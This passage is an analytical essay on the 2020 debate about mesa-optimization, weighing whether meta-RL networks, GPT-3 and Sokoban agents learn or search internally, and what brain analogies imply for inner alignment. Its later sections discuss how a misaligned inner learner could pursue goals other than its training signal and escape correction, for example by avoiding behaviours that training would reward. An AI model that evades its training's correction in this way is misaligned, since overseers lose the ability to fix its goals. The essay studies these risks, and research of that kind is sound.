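By this standard the DeepMind bandit network is a specialist, since even a small change, from linked to independent arms, made it do worse. Demski himself wrote that he had no idea whether the RL examples were true mesa-learning.

### GPT-3 and the difference between locating and learning

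Vaniver, commenting on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, made a similar distinction between two things a model might do while it runs. In task location, it can already do many tasks and has to recognise which one it faces. In task learning, it acquires an ability that training did not supply. Vaniver cared about the difference because people might judge a system safe because it lacks some ability, and task learning could give it that ability after they have checked.

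Task location describes the bandit network well, since the network only has to identify which member of a familiar family of bandits it faces. It couldn't have learned in training which arm gives more reward this time, but it did learn there how to find out.

Vaniver admitted that the two categories blur into each other. A model may do well in a situation it never saw in training because that situation lies between familiar ones, or because an abstraction it learned in training still applies. Vaniver also warned that people might come to call anything models can do "location", just as some people deny that anything computers can already do is artificial intelligence.

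Shah agreed that "mesa-optimization" could mean task learning, but thought the DeepMind paper was roughly zero evidence for it. He said that people who had reported becoming more worried about mesa-optimization were citing evidence that showed almost nothing about what happens while a model runs, so they must mean something else by the word.

In his discussion with Demski, Shah said the difference between a good conditional model and a general-purpose learner was one of degree, like that between warm and hot water rather than water and ice. He asked whether even human reasoning was general-purpose. He had heard, but hadn't checked, that neural networks can surpass people on problems like understanding DNA with far less computation. He suggested that gradient descent may be the real general-purpose learning algorithm and human reasoning a very good conditional model.

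Demski accepted that there was no clear boundary but thought that a system's position on the spectrum mattered for inner alignment. If GPT-3 only locates tasks it already learned in training, its training data highly constrains its behaviour. If it learns on the fly, its behaviour is less constrained, and it has more room to pursue the wrong goal competently. This difference is a better reason to care about the distinction than the labels are. However, Demski described his argument as an intuition about interpolation and extrapolation, and he gave no measurements.

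Branwen brought GPT-3 into the discussion by pointing out to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been alarmed by the DeepMind result, that GPT-3 also improves with frozen weights. Demski had seen only speculative remarks about an inner optimizer in GPT-3, and he considered why the two cases were treated differently. One possible reason was that text prediction sounds harmless, while an RL agent sounds like something that pursues goals. Demski called this completely spurious because he saw no reason why an inner learner should be more of an agent in one case than in the other. He also doubted that GPT-3's lack of a recurrent memory should matter if it achieved the same results without one.

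GPT-3 might still only locate tasks. Nostalgebraist, a blogger who had written a critical post about GPT-3, argued that it was probably recognising the text in its prompt as arithmetic rather than learning arithmetic from the few examples there. But Demski was unsure how to classify GPT-3's parodies of Harry Potter. They draw on a huge amount of prior knowledge, and GPT-3 couldn't have learned to write them in an alien language without changing its weights. Still, it was doing well at a novel task after a minimal demonstration. Hubinger said he had long held that language modelling, as a task, "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers".

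Later research found support for both descriptions. Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in a prompt's examples with random ones, and performance barely dropped, which suggests that the examples mostly help the model identify the task. But language models can also solve standard regression and classification problems using only examples in the prompt. In MIT's *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, Ekin Akyürek, a researcher there, hypothesizes that models learning from a prompt are learning to perform new tasks, not just matching patterns from training. Which description fits may well differ from one task to another, even for the same model.

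### How could Hubinger call RL² close and the result no evidence?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues distinguished mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which the task itself is to produce a good optimizer. A mesa-optimizer can arise on any task where optimizing internally helps the model. They noted that researchers can also do meta-learning "by attempting to make use of mesa-optimization instead", and gave the 2016 papers by Wang and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues as examples. They wrote that this kind of research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research".

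A simple model elsewhere in their paper helps explain why they thought so. Suppose that training can apply a total of $P$ bits of optimization and must prepare a network for $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network can also do $x$ bits of optimization itself when it runs, and training has to spend $f(x)$ bits to make it capable of that. The optimization applied to each situation is then

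$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

The optimization that training applies directly to policies is divided among all $N$ situations, but the network can apply its own $x$ bits in full to whichever situation it is in. If training uses $c$ of its $P$ bits to produce each bit of the network's own optimization, so that $f(x) = cx$, the total for each situation is $P/N + (1 - c/N)\,x$. This increases with $x$ exactly when $N$ is greater than $c$. Varied tasks therefore favour networks that do their own optimization, and meta-RL researchers vary the tasks on purpose.

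The model fits bandits less well than it seems to. There are infinitely many two-armed bandits, but a player who knows the odds needs only two policies, always left and always right, so $N$ is 2. The model leaves out the main reason the bandit network has to adapt, which is that it only finds out which policy to use during the episode.

"Closest" ranks areas of research and doesn't mean that any particular network met the definition. The passage attributes the stronger statements to the researchers, who "claim" that their networks do reinforcement learning of their own. Hubinger, who commented on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* in August 2020, didn't count the result as evidence because he thought it revealed nothing about the internal structure of models. Mikulik suggested that a network might predict the reward for each possible action and choose the best, but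 doubted that existing meta-learners did anything so sophisticated. Hubinger agreed that they probably didn't.

These positions are consistent. One can think that a kind of training is likely to produce internal search and still deny that good performance shows it has done so, because a network without search could perform just as well. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, however, Hubinger and colleagues cited Duan and colleagues' paper as showing that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. Since Duan and colleagues had measured only performance, the footnote uses "optimization" more loosely than the 2019 paper's own definition allows.

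### How people use the word now

The term "mesa-optimizer" is still ambiguous. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of a language model that researchers had trained to seek high scores from a reward model (a program that rates answers), one reader asked whether the model was a mesa-optimizer, since they had thought those were still basically theoretical. Another replied that every large language model since GPT-3 has been one, because they all do "search/optimization/learning" as the GPT-3 paper described. The commenter then called this a weak sense of the word, and guessed that the model under discussion was about as much of a mesa-optimizer as one that follows strange and detailed instructions in a prompt. The first reader accepted that the distinction must be more specific.

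If the standard is learning with frozen weights, the claim about language models has been true since 2020. But the slashes join things that Demski and Hubinger had taken care to separate. GPT-3's improvement after a few examples shows learning in the broad sense, but not that the model searches or has an objective of its own.

In machine learning research, the prefix "mesa" has come to cover networks that optimize an implicit objective. Researchers who reverse-engineered transformers trained on simple sequences found strong evidence that early layers group and copy parts of the input into a small training set, which implicitly defines an objective, and that deeper layers optimize that objective to make a prediction. They then designed a "mesa-layer" that solves such a problem directly. The behavior found in these transformers is much closer to the 2019 definition than good performance on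 a bandit task is, because the network optimizes something internally. But the 2019 definition requires an explicit objective, while the transformers' objective is implicit and concerns only how well a prediction fits the examples. Demski's stricter idea of a general-purpose learner has also lasted. Jürgen Schmidhuber's research group, for example, has been working on ways for AI systems to discover general-purpose learning algorithms on their own.

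Newer language models have made the search definition harder to apply. Shah argued in 2022 that search is computationally inefficient compared with heuristics, and that training would select strongly for efficiency. A later commenter found this ironic, given how OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, seem to work. The same commenter thought Wentworth had a different kind of search in mind, one that works down from a problem's constraints instead of generating many attempts and discarding the bad ones. A model that writes out several approaches to a problem and picks one is visibly generating and comparing candidates. But the goal it compares them against usually comes from the user's request and changes with the next one, which brings back Shah's question of what such a system's mesa-objective would be.

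## Was there any search inside the network?

In the comments on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Scholl described an experiment that he thought came close to showing search. It tested whether a learner repeats whatever has been rewarded or plans by looking ahead. Scholl wrote that the researchers had concluded their network planned, which sounded to him like search, but he wondered whether he was confused and asked Shah. Shah didn't discuss the test in his reply.

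### Common and rare transitions

The test is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues published in 2011 to distinguish two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and raises it when a reward follows. A model-based learner knows what its actions tend to lead to, and when it has to choose, it looks ahead to work out their values.

In the version that Wang and colleagues used in 2018, each trial starts with a choice between left and right, which leads to one of two states, X or Y. Left leads to X 80% of the time and to Y 20% of the time, and right does the opposite. The 80% transitions are called common and the 20% ones rare. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and on every trial there is a 2.5% chance that these probabilities swap.

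Suppose the player goes left, lands in Y by a rare transition, and gets a reward. A model-free learner has received a reward after going left, so it tends to go left again. A model-based learner infers that Y is probably the good state and, because going right usually leads there, tends to switch.

Switching is correct. If the player had no idea beforehand which state was the good one, Y is 90% likely to be the good one after the reward. Leaving aside the small chance of a swap, the expected reward is now $0.9 \cdot 0.9 + 0.1 \cdot 0.1 = 0.82$ from Y and 0.18 from X. Going left again has an expected reward of $0.8 \cdot 0.18 + 0.2 \cdot 0.82 = 0.31$, and going right has 0.69.

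| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat its choice | repeat its choice |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat its choice | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat its choice |

With its weights frozen, the DeepMind network followed the pattern in the last column. Wang and colleagues trained eight copies from different random seeds. They plotted how often the networks repeated a choice but did not print the numbers, and they described the pattern as purely model-based. The people in Daw's experiment had shown a mixture of model-based and model-free behavior.

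The researchers also compared prediction errors, which measure how much better or worse than expected each step went. They calculated these for one of the eight networks over 30 test episodes, using the network's own estimates of future reward, and for a planning program and a model-free program that went through the same trials. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's ($r^2 = 0.89$). After the researchers removed the part of the model-free program's errors that was shared with the planner's, the rest accounted for essentially none ($r^2 = 5.8 \times 10^{-7}$).

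An earlier version of the experiment, in the 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues, gave the same pattern of choices. In that version, the common transitions happened 75% of the time and the good state stayed the same for the whole episode. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, the network performed at chance, as it had on the bandit tasks.

### A habit that looks like a plan

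The network learned to behave like a planner through a model-free method, and this is a real finding. But in this task, that behavior is easy to produce without looking ahead, so it doesn't support Scholl's reading.

Let $b$ be the probability, given what the player has seen, that X is the good state. The player should expect a reward of $0.1 + 0.8b$ from X and $0.9 - 0.8b$ from Y. Left leads to X 80% of the time and right only 20%, so the advantage of going left is

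$$V(\text{left}) - V(\text{right}) = (0.8 - 0.2)\,\big[(0.1 + 0.8b) - (0.9 - 0.8b)\big] = 0.48\,(2b - 1).$$

This is positive whenever $b$ is above one half. The transition probabilities contribute only the constant factor $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, which affects the size of the advantage but not its sign. The best policy is therefore to go left if X has been giving rewards and right if Y has. A planner recomputes this policy on every trial, but a network can store the two associations in its weights during training and make no further use of the transition probabilities.

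Even a crude form of this habit reproduces every entry in the model-based column. Suppose a player chooses the action associated with the last state if that state gave a reward, and the other action if it didn't. After going left and landing in Y, this player goes right if Y gave a reward and left again if it didn't. The player doesn't need to remember which action it chose last time.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already warned neuroscientists about this kind of problem. They simulated a range of strategies on the two-step task and found that model-free strategies can "masquerade as being model-based" under certain conditions, including after some changes to the task that looked harmless. They also described a tension in the task's design, because players' choices have to be random enough for researchers to tell the strategies apart, but the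 task has to be predictable enough to be worth a player's effort.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes the shortcut, a mapping from the recently rewarded state to a first-step action, and a way to block it. In that experiment, the common and rare transitions occasionally swapped. If left leads to X with probability $q$ and right does so with probability $1-q$, the advantage of going left becomes $0.8\,(2q-1)(2b-1)$. Its sign now depends on both $q$ and $b$, each of which can change, so a fixed mapping from the rewarded state to an action is wrong whenever the transitions have swapped.

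In both DeepMind papers, the transitions were the same in every episode, in training and in testing, so the habit and the plan would never have led to different choices. Reversing the transitions wouldn't settle whether a meta-RL network was planning, because a network trained on thousands of reversals could learn to track which state gives more reward and which way the transitions run, and store a choice for each of the four combinations.

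In one analysis in the 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues measured how transitions and rewards from up to five trials back influenced the network's choices, and compared the result with data from rats. They wrote that the pattern in the rats rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism. The result counts against the crude habit above, because a player who remembers only the last trial shows no influence from earlier ones, but it leaves open a habit based on a running score of which state has been giving rewards.

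The prediction errors have the same weakness. The planning program in that comparison based its expected reward in each state directly on its estimate of which state was the good one. A network that keeps an equivalent estimate and has learned how much reward usually follows will make nearly the same errors, whether it chooses by looking ahead or by habit. The high $r^2$ is good evidence that the network had learned the structure of the task, but little evidence about how the network chose.

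In 2016, Wang and colleagues cited Akam, Costa and Dayan and wrote that they suspected their network worked as a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task's state. In 2018 they put "model-based" in quotation marks in the heading of the simulation, and *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* does the same when it lists the result. Scholl's summary, that the researchers took the evidence to imply look-ahead planning, omits this doubt.

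### Why training would produce the pattern

Reward also explains why the network was classed as model-based. In the 2018 version of the task, a player who is always told which state is good earns $0.8 \cdot 0.9 + 0.2 \cdot 0.1 = 0.74$ per trial. Guessing earns 0.50, repeating a rewarded choice and switching after an unrewarded one earns about 0.61, and the crude habit based on states earns about 0.68. Training on reward therefore favours the behaviour that neuroscientists interpret as planning, whether or not planning produces it.

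Whether a trained network looks model-based depends on how the researchers designed the task. In the original version, each first choice led to its common state 70% of the time, and the player then chose between options whose chances of reward drifted slowly between 25% and 75%. Wouter Kool and colleagues showed by simulation, in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), that planning does not improve performance on that version, so training on it would have done little to make a network look model-based. Citing Kool's work, Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a variant in which planning does improve performance.

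### The maze solver

Scholl's other example was the maze experiment by Duan and colleagues. Even on the usual understanding of search, he wrote, he found it hard to imagine how the agent could find its way out quickly and reliably "without doing something reasonably describable as searching". (The agent had to reach a red target block, not an exit.)

The agent searched the maze on its first attempt in the sense that it moved around until it saw the target. Hubinger's definition requires search inside the system, which would have to generate possible routes and compare them. An agent that always follows the wall on its left will get around many mazes without comparing anything and, given enough time, will find the target in most of them. If it then stores its successful turns in memory and repeats them, its second attempt will be shorter than the first.

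The maze is still a better place to look for planning than the two-step task. Duan and colleagues described the best strategy as exploring efficiently on the first attempt and then acting optimally on what that attempt revealed. Acting optimally would mean working out the shortest route from a partial map, including shortcuts that the agent has seen but never taken. There are far too many mazes to store an answer for each, so training on varied mazes may well favour a general method of finding routes. Wang and colleagues cited a 2007 study by Ilin and colleagues in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a standard way of computing best routes.

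Duan and colleagues didn't check whether their agent used shortcuts instead of planning. It also fell well short of the best strategy, since on the larger mazes its second attempt was often longer than its first. A perfect agent would probably need to plan in Scholl's example, but this one might have got by with memory and good exploration habits.

### What behaviour can reveal

Shah's objection applies to all of these results. He argued that if a mesa-optimizer has to search, nobody can recognise one by watching it in its training environment, because a network that has only memorised what good behaviour looks like may act the same way. He added that the DeepMind paper was only about behaviour, and Hubinger discounted the result for much the same reason.

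The two-step task illustrates this well, because planning and habit can lead to the same choice on every trial. Shah's description of the paper is slightly too narrow, since Wang and colleagues also looked at the activity of the network's units and, in the volatility simulation, switched two of them off. They learned what the network keeps track of, but not whether it compares options before it chooses.

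The objection is too strong as a general rule, though, because behaviour is evidence for search whenever a system that searches is more likely to produce it than one that doesn't. The two-step task has only two associations to store, so the network is at least as likely to be using a habit as a plan. If a network played a game well from billions of positions it had not encountered in training, memorised answers would be a poor explanation, but good general heuristics might still be enough.

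Researchers can also test for search by giving a network extra computation steps without new information. The extra steps may improve an answer that the network computes step by step, but not one it has stored. None of DeepMind's simulations tested this. Their network updated its state once per time step, which is enough to compare two arms but allows little computation for evaluating long sequences of actions.

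### Comparing memories

Two months after the debate, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) looked inside networks of this type in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Mikulik, the first author, had argued with Hubinger in the threads about whether training has to produce an inner learner. The group tested the claim by Ortega and colleagues that meta-training pushes agents towards Bayes-optimal behaviour. They trained networks with memory on several prediction and bandit tasks that were simple enough for them to know the best possible strategy.

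First they compared behaviour, and found that the trained networks and the Bayes-optimal players acted alike. They then compared structure, borrowing an idea from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if there is a way to translate the second machine's internal states into the first machine's, so that the two stay in step. Suppose machine $M$ has memory state $m$, which the update $u_M(m, x)$ changes after each new observation $x$, and produces the output $\pi_M(m)$. Machine $N$ simulates $M$ if some translation $\varphi$ satisfies

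$$\pi_N(\varphi(m)) = \pi_M(m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi(u_M(m,x)) = u_N(\varphi(m), x).$$

The first condition requires corresponding states to produce the same outputs. The second requires that translating and then updating gives the same result as updating and then translating. With neural networks, both conditions hold approximately at best.

The linked bandit shows why testing whether two players can simulate each other is stricter than comparing their choices. Suppose one player records every result in order, another keeps only a net tally, and both choose the arm the tally favours. Their choices are identical, so watching them play would never reveal that they differ internally. The tally-keeper can simulate the list-keeper because every list translates into a tally, but the list-keeper can't simulate the tally-keeper, because a win for each arm returns the tally to zero while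 the list never becomes empty again.

Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks and Bayes-optimal players share a similar structure, meaning that one can approximately simulate the other. They also showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of the training process, so training doesn't push an agent out of that state once it gets there. This supports Branwen's claim about Bayesian inference much better than anything available in August 2020, because it concerns what the networks hold in memory as well as what they choose. However, the evidence comes from new networks on simple tasks. The researchers suggested that the method might also work on tasks where nobody can calculate the best player, but the same check would be impossible there.

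The result doesn't show whether the networks search. On the linked bandit, one player might choose by the tally's sign, while another might use the tally to calculate each arm's expected reward and compare them. Only the second does anything like search, yet both have the same memory states, updates and outputs, so each simulates the other perfectly. The comparison covers what a system carries from one step to the next, but a search could happen entirely within a step.

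Mikulik and colleagues' result also leaves open whether the networks represent an objective. The later paper *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimality as the implicit solution to a numerical optimization problem. Bayes-optimal agents maximize expected reward regardless of how widely rewards vary, and they treat situations they know little about as if they knew the odds. The researchers changed the training procedure and got agents that were sensitive to risk and ambiguity. An agent's apparent attitude to reward can therefore come from its training, without the network explicitly representing a goal.

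Later work that builds directly on DeepMind's model does include planning, but the designers built in the ability to plan. As *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* mentions, Jensen and colleagues extended the model in 2023. They let a meta-RL agent pause before moving to imagine sequences of actions sampled from its own policy. In a navigation task, the agent learned to use this option when thinking was worth the time.

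### Planning in a puzzle game

The best evidence that training alone can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Sokoban is a common test of planning because the player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with an ordinary model-free algorithm. They gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure, but its architecture let it run several rounds of internal computation before each move. The network solved many puzzles it had never seen, and it solved more when the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move. This improvement is consistent with search inside the network, but it is only behavioural evidence.

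In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied the same type of network using probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For each square of the board, they could read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together these directions amount to a plan of the moves ahead, and Bush and colleagues could watch the plan form and change over the network's rounds of computation.

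A probe can pick up information that a network holds but doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the activations to write in a different plan, and the agent's route changed to match. In training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation. The network's planning resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once.

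Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues had independently trained such a network and found that it sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra computation before it committed to a course of action. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), they worked out part of the mechanism. Some of the network's internal channels represent movement in particular directions, and learned filters extend a path square by square. The strength of the activity acts roughly like a value and determines which of two competing paths survives. They also found that the network differs from textbook search, for example by treating each box separately instead of representing the whole board as one state.

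This is far closer to Hubinger's definition than the two-step result is. The network generates partial plans, some of them compete, and the winner determines what the agent does. It is less clear whether the network has an explicit objective, because the strengths that decide between paths are learned in training and may not form a goal that one could identify or replace.

The Sokoban agents are not meta-RL agents. They train on one game with one set of rules, and they see the whole board from the start, so no information is hidden from them during an episode. They do better with more time because they do more computation on the same information, whereas the bandit network does better on later trials because it has received more information. Having one of these abilities does not imply having the other.

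The Sokoban studies show that a model-free algorithm can produce internal planning in a general-purpose recurrent network whose designers didn't build a planner into it, which people could reasonably doubt in 2020. The studies can't show that DeepMind's networks of 2016 and 2018 planned, and the difference between the tasks suggests that those networks had little need to. No network could store a separate solution for every Sokoban board, whereas the two-step task requires only two associations and a running score.

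## Does the comparison with the brain support the worry about misaligned inner learners?

Scholl's post also contained an argument from the brain, which doesn't depend on whether DeepMind's networks searched. If Wang and colleagues are right, learning driven by dopamine builds a second learner in the human prefrontal cortex. In 2020, human minds were the only generally intelligent systems available to study. If they contain an inner learner created by another learner, artificial systems of similar ability might well contain one too, and it might pursue something other than what the outer learning process rewarded. Scholl reported that the DeepMind researchers had reasoned similarly about capability, since a counterpart in the brain would suggest that their technique could scale to very complex tasks.

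In the comments on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, he asked why, if people have this structure, it so rarely goes badly wrong. He suspected that misalignment inside the brain was common, and named addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder as possible cases. The clearest candidate he could think of for a catastrophic case, meaning one fatal to the organism, was anorexia. He could easily imagine minds of this kind always killing their owners once they became powerful enough, or ending up with goals unrecognisably different from the ones that shaped them. Neither seems to happen, so he wondered whether brains use "some sort of alignment-relevant tech".

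### Evolution, dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that humanity is a catastrophic inner alignment failure. Evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on), but only a tiny fraction of people could define it. Scholl answered that humans might have diverged catastrophically from what evolution selected for without regularly suffering catastrophic conflict within their own brains.

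Yudkowsky's point is about evolution as the outer process and the whole person as the product, which is also how *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the human example. Scholl's puzzle is about the dopamine system as the outer learner and the prefrontal cortex as the inner one. The same behaviour can be a failure by one standard and a success by the other:

| Behaviour | Passing on genes | The brain's own reward signal |
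|---|---|---|
| Eating when hungry | Serves it | Follows it |
| Taking an addictive drug | Harms it | Follows it |
| Refusing the drug for fear of addiction | Serves it | Goes against it |

Addiction is therefore a poor example of what Scholl was looking for. Another commenter had also offered drugs and pornography as evidence that humans suffer from mesa-optimization, and was told that this was a conflict with natural selection, whereas the post was about something "one level deeper". If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, then in a person who comes to want a drug, the inner learner has done what its training rewarded. The two learners conflict in an addict who wants to quit.

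The evolutionary case establishes that an optimization process can produce capable agents that don't pursue its criterion, but it is weaker evidence about how often training does so. One commenter pointed out that natural selection works on a population and follows different update rules from deep learning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, made the related objection that the animals of one generation perform many billions of steps of learning during their lives, everything they learned is lost when they die, and differences in reproduction then shift the balance of traits slightly. An outer process like that has few opportunities to correct what an individual wants, while dopamine has many.

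### Would anyone notice?

Demski questioned why Scholl expected an inner alignment failure to look dysfunctional. He appealed to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals need many of the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, so a misaligned inner learner would still want its owner to eat, earn money and avoid accidents. Another commenter compared this to governments. Russia went through a revolution, a civil war and purges, yet to other nations it remained a country trying to extend its influence and resist incursions.

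This removes Scholl's puzzle, but it also makes it harder to use the brain as evidence of danger. If aligned and misaligned inner learners both look functional, people's ordinary behavior can't show that theirs is misaligned. Demski did name one visible consequence of misalignment, that humans pursue a greater variety of final goals than genetics can account for. But that would also happen if every inner learner followed its reward faithfully, since people have different experiences. Someone praised a lot for playing the violin will want different things from someone praised for football.

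Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI on LessWrong, gave a different answer. He argued that the outer reward selected the inner learner and keeps correcting it on a timescale similar to that of the inner learner's own activity. Evolution takes at least a generation to act on a person's bad goals. In DeepMind's theory, dopamine changes synapses over minutes or longer, so a prefrontal cortex that kept steering a person towards unrewarding things would gradually stop doing so.

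Sotala's explanation of why brains are fairly stable and people mostly function is plausible, but it depends on the outer learner continuing to learn. DeepMind froze the weights during its tests, so nothing could have corrected an inner learner that went wrong. The same is true of an AI system deployed with frozen weights. The explanation therefore offers little reassurance about such a system unless its developers keep training it or it never meets anything very different from its training.

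Demski raised another objection, which applies even when correction continues. An ascetic who understands that pleasures would change what he wants can arrange his life to avoid them. The reward system then never retrains him, because he never does the things it would reward.

The training rule that DeepMind used has the same weakness in a simple form. Suppose a policy chooses option A with probability $p = \sigma(w)$ and option B otherwise, where $w$ is a single weight and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the average rewards. The average update to $w$ is proportional to

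$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B).$$

If the policy chooses A half the time, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. If it chooses A 1% of the time, the factor is 0.0099, so training moves it towards A about 25 times more slowly, however good A is. At $p = 0$ it doesn't move at all. The full rule includes a term that discourages settling too early, which partly guards against this. The ascetic escapes correction on purpose, but a network that rarely tries A can escape it without foresight. To escape it on purpose, an artificial inner learner would have to model its own training, which none of the DeepMind tasks required.

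### Steered optimizers

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain algorithms and AI safety, didn't much like the DeepMind paper and rejected the word "mesa-optimizer" for the brain at the level of dopamine and cortex. He preferred "steered optimizer", which he had introduced a month earlier in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (2020).

Mesa-optimizers come from a search over algorithms, so nobody knows in advance what the inner algorithm will be. In Byrnes's other scenario, programmers write the inner algorithm. It learns about the world, plans and acts, and nobody ever resets it, so its run may be one very long episode. An outer layer monitors it and sends signals, of which reward is the simplest. The inner algorithm tries to infer what causes the reward, adopts that as a goal and makes plans to get more of it.

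Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with the neocortex as the inner layer and older parts of the brain doing the steering. Evolution takes the programmer's place. Someone tries a new food, finds it delicious, and now has a new goal of eating it again, which may lead to elaborate plans such as shopping at a different grocery store. (He also allows that the brain fits both scenarios at once, because evolution did search over algorithms for the whole brain.)

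Steering doesn't remove the inner alignment problem, because the inner layer's goals may still differ from the formula the outer layer uses to calculate reward. Byrnes's example is a person who avoids a drug for fear of addiction. The brain can't install the new goal until the drug enters the body, so the person can defeat the steering by planning ahead. Byrnes also described practically every "productivity hack" as a scheme to manipulate one's own future reward signals. In reply to a reader, he wrote that he would commit today to altering his brain if making the world a better place ever stopped feeling fulfilling, but wouldn't mind ceasing to enjoy chocolate. His attitude resembles that of Demski's ascetic, although it suggests that people defend only some of their goals against correction.

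Byrnes and DeepMind disagree about where the brain's learning algorithm comes from, not only about what to call it. Wang and colleagues think dopamine creates the prefrontal learning algorithm during an animal's life, while Byrnes thinks the cortex has its learning algorithm from the start and reward gives it goals. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he extended the argument to adult thought. He wrote that human learning edits the mind every second, and that without this editing, what a person has learned so far would be "like an amnesiac". If he is right, Scholl's argument rests on a false premise, that an adult has a finished inner learner that could run by itself.

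Byrnes doubts that an automated search is a good way to find learning algorithms, which he considers simple in principle but which take a lot of computation to run. He conceded that GPT-3's trained network is a learning algorithm in some sense, but not the type he thinks general intelligence requires. His objection is therefore about how much an inner learner can do without outside changes to its weights. DeepMind's networks had already learned short tasks through their activity alone.

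Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a later essay that takes up Byrnes's work, gives one possible answer to Scholl's question about alignment technology. Its author has proposed since 2016 that evolution probably built many highly specific training signals, each teaching a different part of the cortex what the animal needs. If so, one can infer little about the brain's safety from networks that DeepMind trained on a single reward.

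### What else could the network have pursued?

A conflict of goals was unlikely in the DeepMind simulations, because the reward the network received as evidence was also the reward it was trained to increase. A network that used this evidence for any other purpose would have received less reward, and training would have corrected it.

In the 2019 maze example, where every door was red, two different goals earned the same reward. For a bandit network, the equivalent goals would be "get rewards" and "make the reward input high", which lead to the same behavior as long as the input is accurate. If someone trained a network on linked bandits, froze its weights, and then reversed the input so that wins appeared as losses and losses as wins, the network would presumably settle on the worse arm. On a 25/75 bandit, it would then collect about 25 rewards in 100 pulls instead of about 75.

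In Wang and colleagues' simulation of blocked and triggered dopamine, the preferences of a network with frozen weights followed a falsified signal. This result can't reveal a mesa-objective, because a network pursuing the signal itself would act the same way as one pursuing reward and treating the false signal as accurate.

Divergence would be easier to produce if the inner learner relied on something that merely accompanies reward, such as the taste of juice. It could then keep choosing a drink that tastes right but no longer earns reward, until the outer learner corrected it. A fair test would train a network with such a cue, then separate the cue from the reward while showing the network both, and see which one it follows. None of the six simulations did this.

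An inner learner doesn't have to respond to reward by repeating what it just did. On the eleven-armed bandit, the network gave up immediate reward for information, but this helped it earn more total reward, which is what it was trained to do.

### How the prefrontal theory has fared

The best direct test so far is a mouse study by Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, which examined a part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. Thirsty mice licked left or right for water, a standard kind of bandit task in this field. The probability of a reward was 0.6 on one side and 0.1 on the other, or 0.525 and 0.175, and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice got better at following recent rewards.

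The researchers first tested whether this slow improvement needs changes to synapses. For three seconds after every choice, in 30 consecutive sessions, they used light to activate a protein that prevents synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex from strengthening. The five mice treated this way learned to use their reward history more slowly than five control littermates. The researchers then did the same to five mice that were already experts, in alternate sessions, and detected no change in how they played.

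Finally, they briefly silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in six expert mice on about 13% of trials. On those trials, past rewards largely stopped affecting the next choice, and the mice fell back on a fixed preference for one side. Their sensitivity to reward mostly recovered on the following trials.

The theory predicts this pattern, in which learning how to adapt requires synaptic change and the adapting itself requires neural activity. The result also counts against Byrnes's picture of an amnesiac, at least for a simple task over the course of a session. The evidence has limits, some of which the researchers stated. Their method didn't block other kinds of synaptic change, including short-lived ones that might support quick learning, and a small effect could go undetected in only five expert mice. Blocking the main kind of synaptic change delayed learning but didn't abolish it. The researchers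 also didn't manipulate dopamine, so they confirmed the division between slow and fast learning but didn't show that dopamine drives the slow part.

Other studies give a mixed picture of the orbitofrontal cortex's role. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* (2020), mice and humans learned a strategy consistent with optimal inference about something they couldn't see, and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex made mice revert to reacting to what was in front of them. That agrees with Hattori and colleagues. But the conclusion Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) reached about rats in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* is hard to reconcile with the region directly guiding the next choice.

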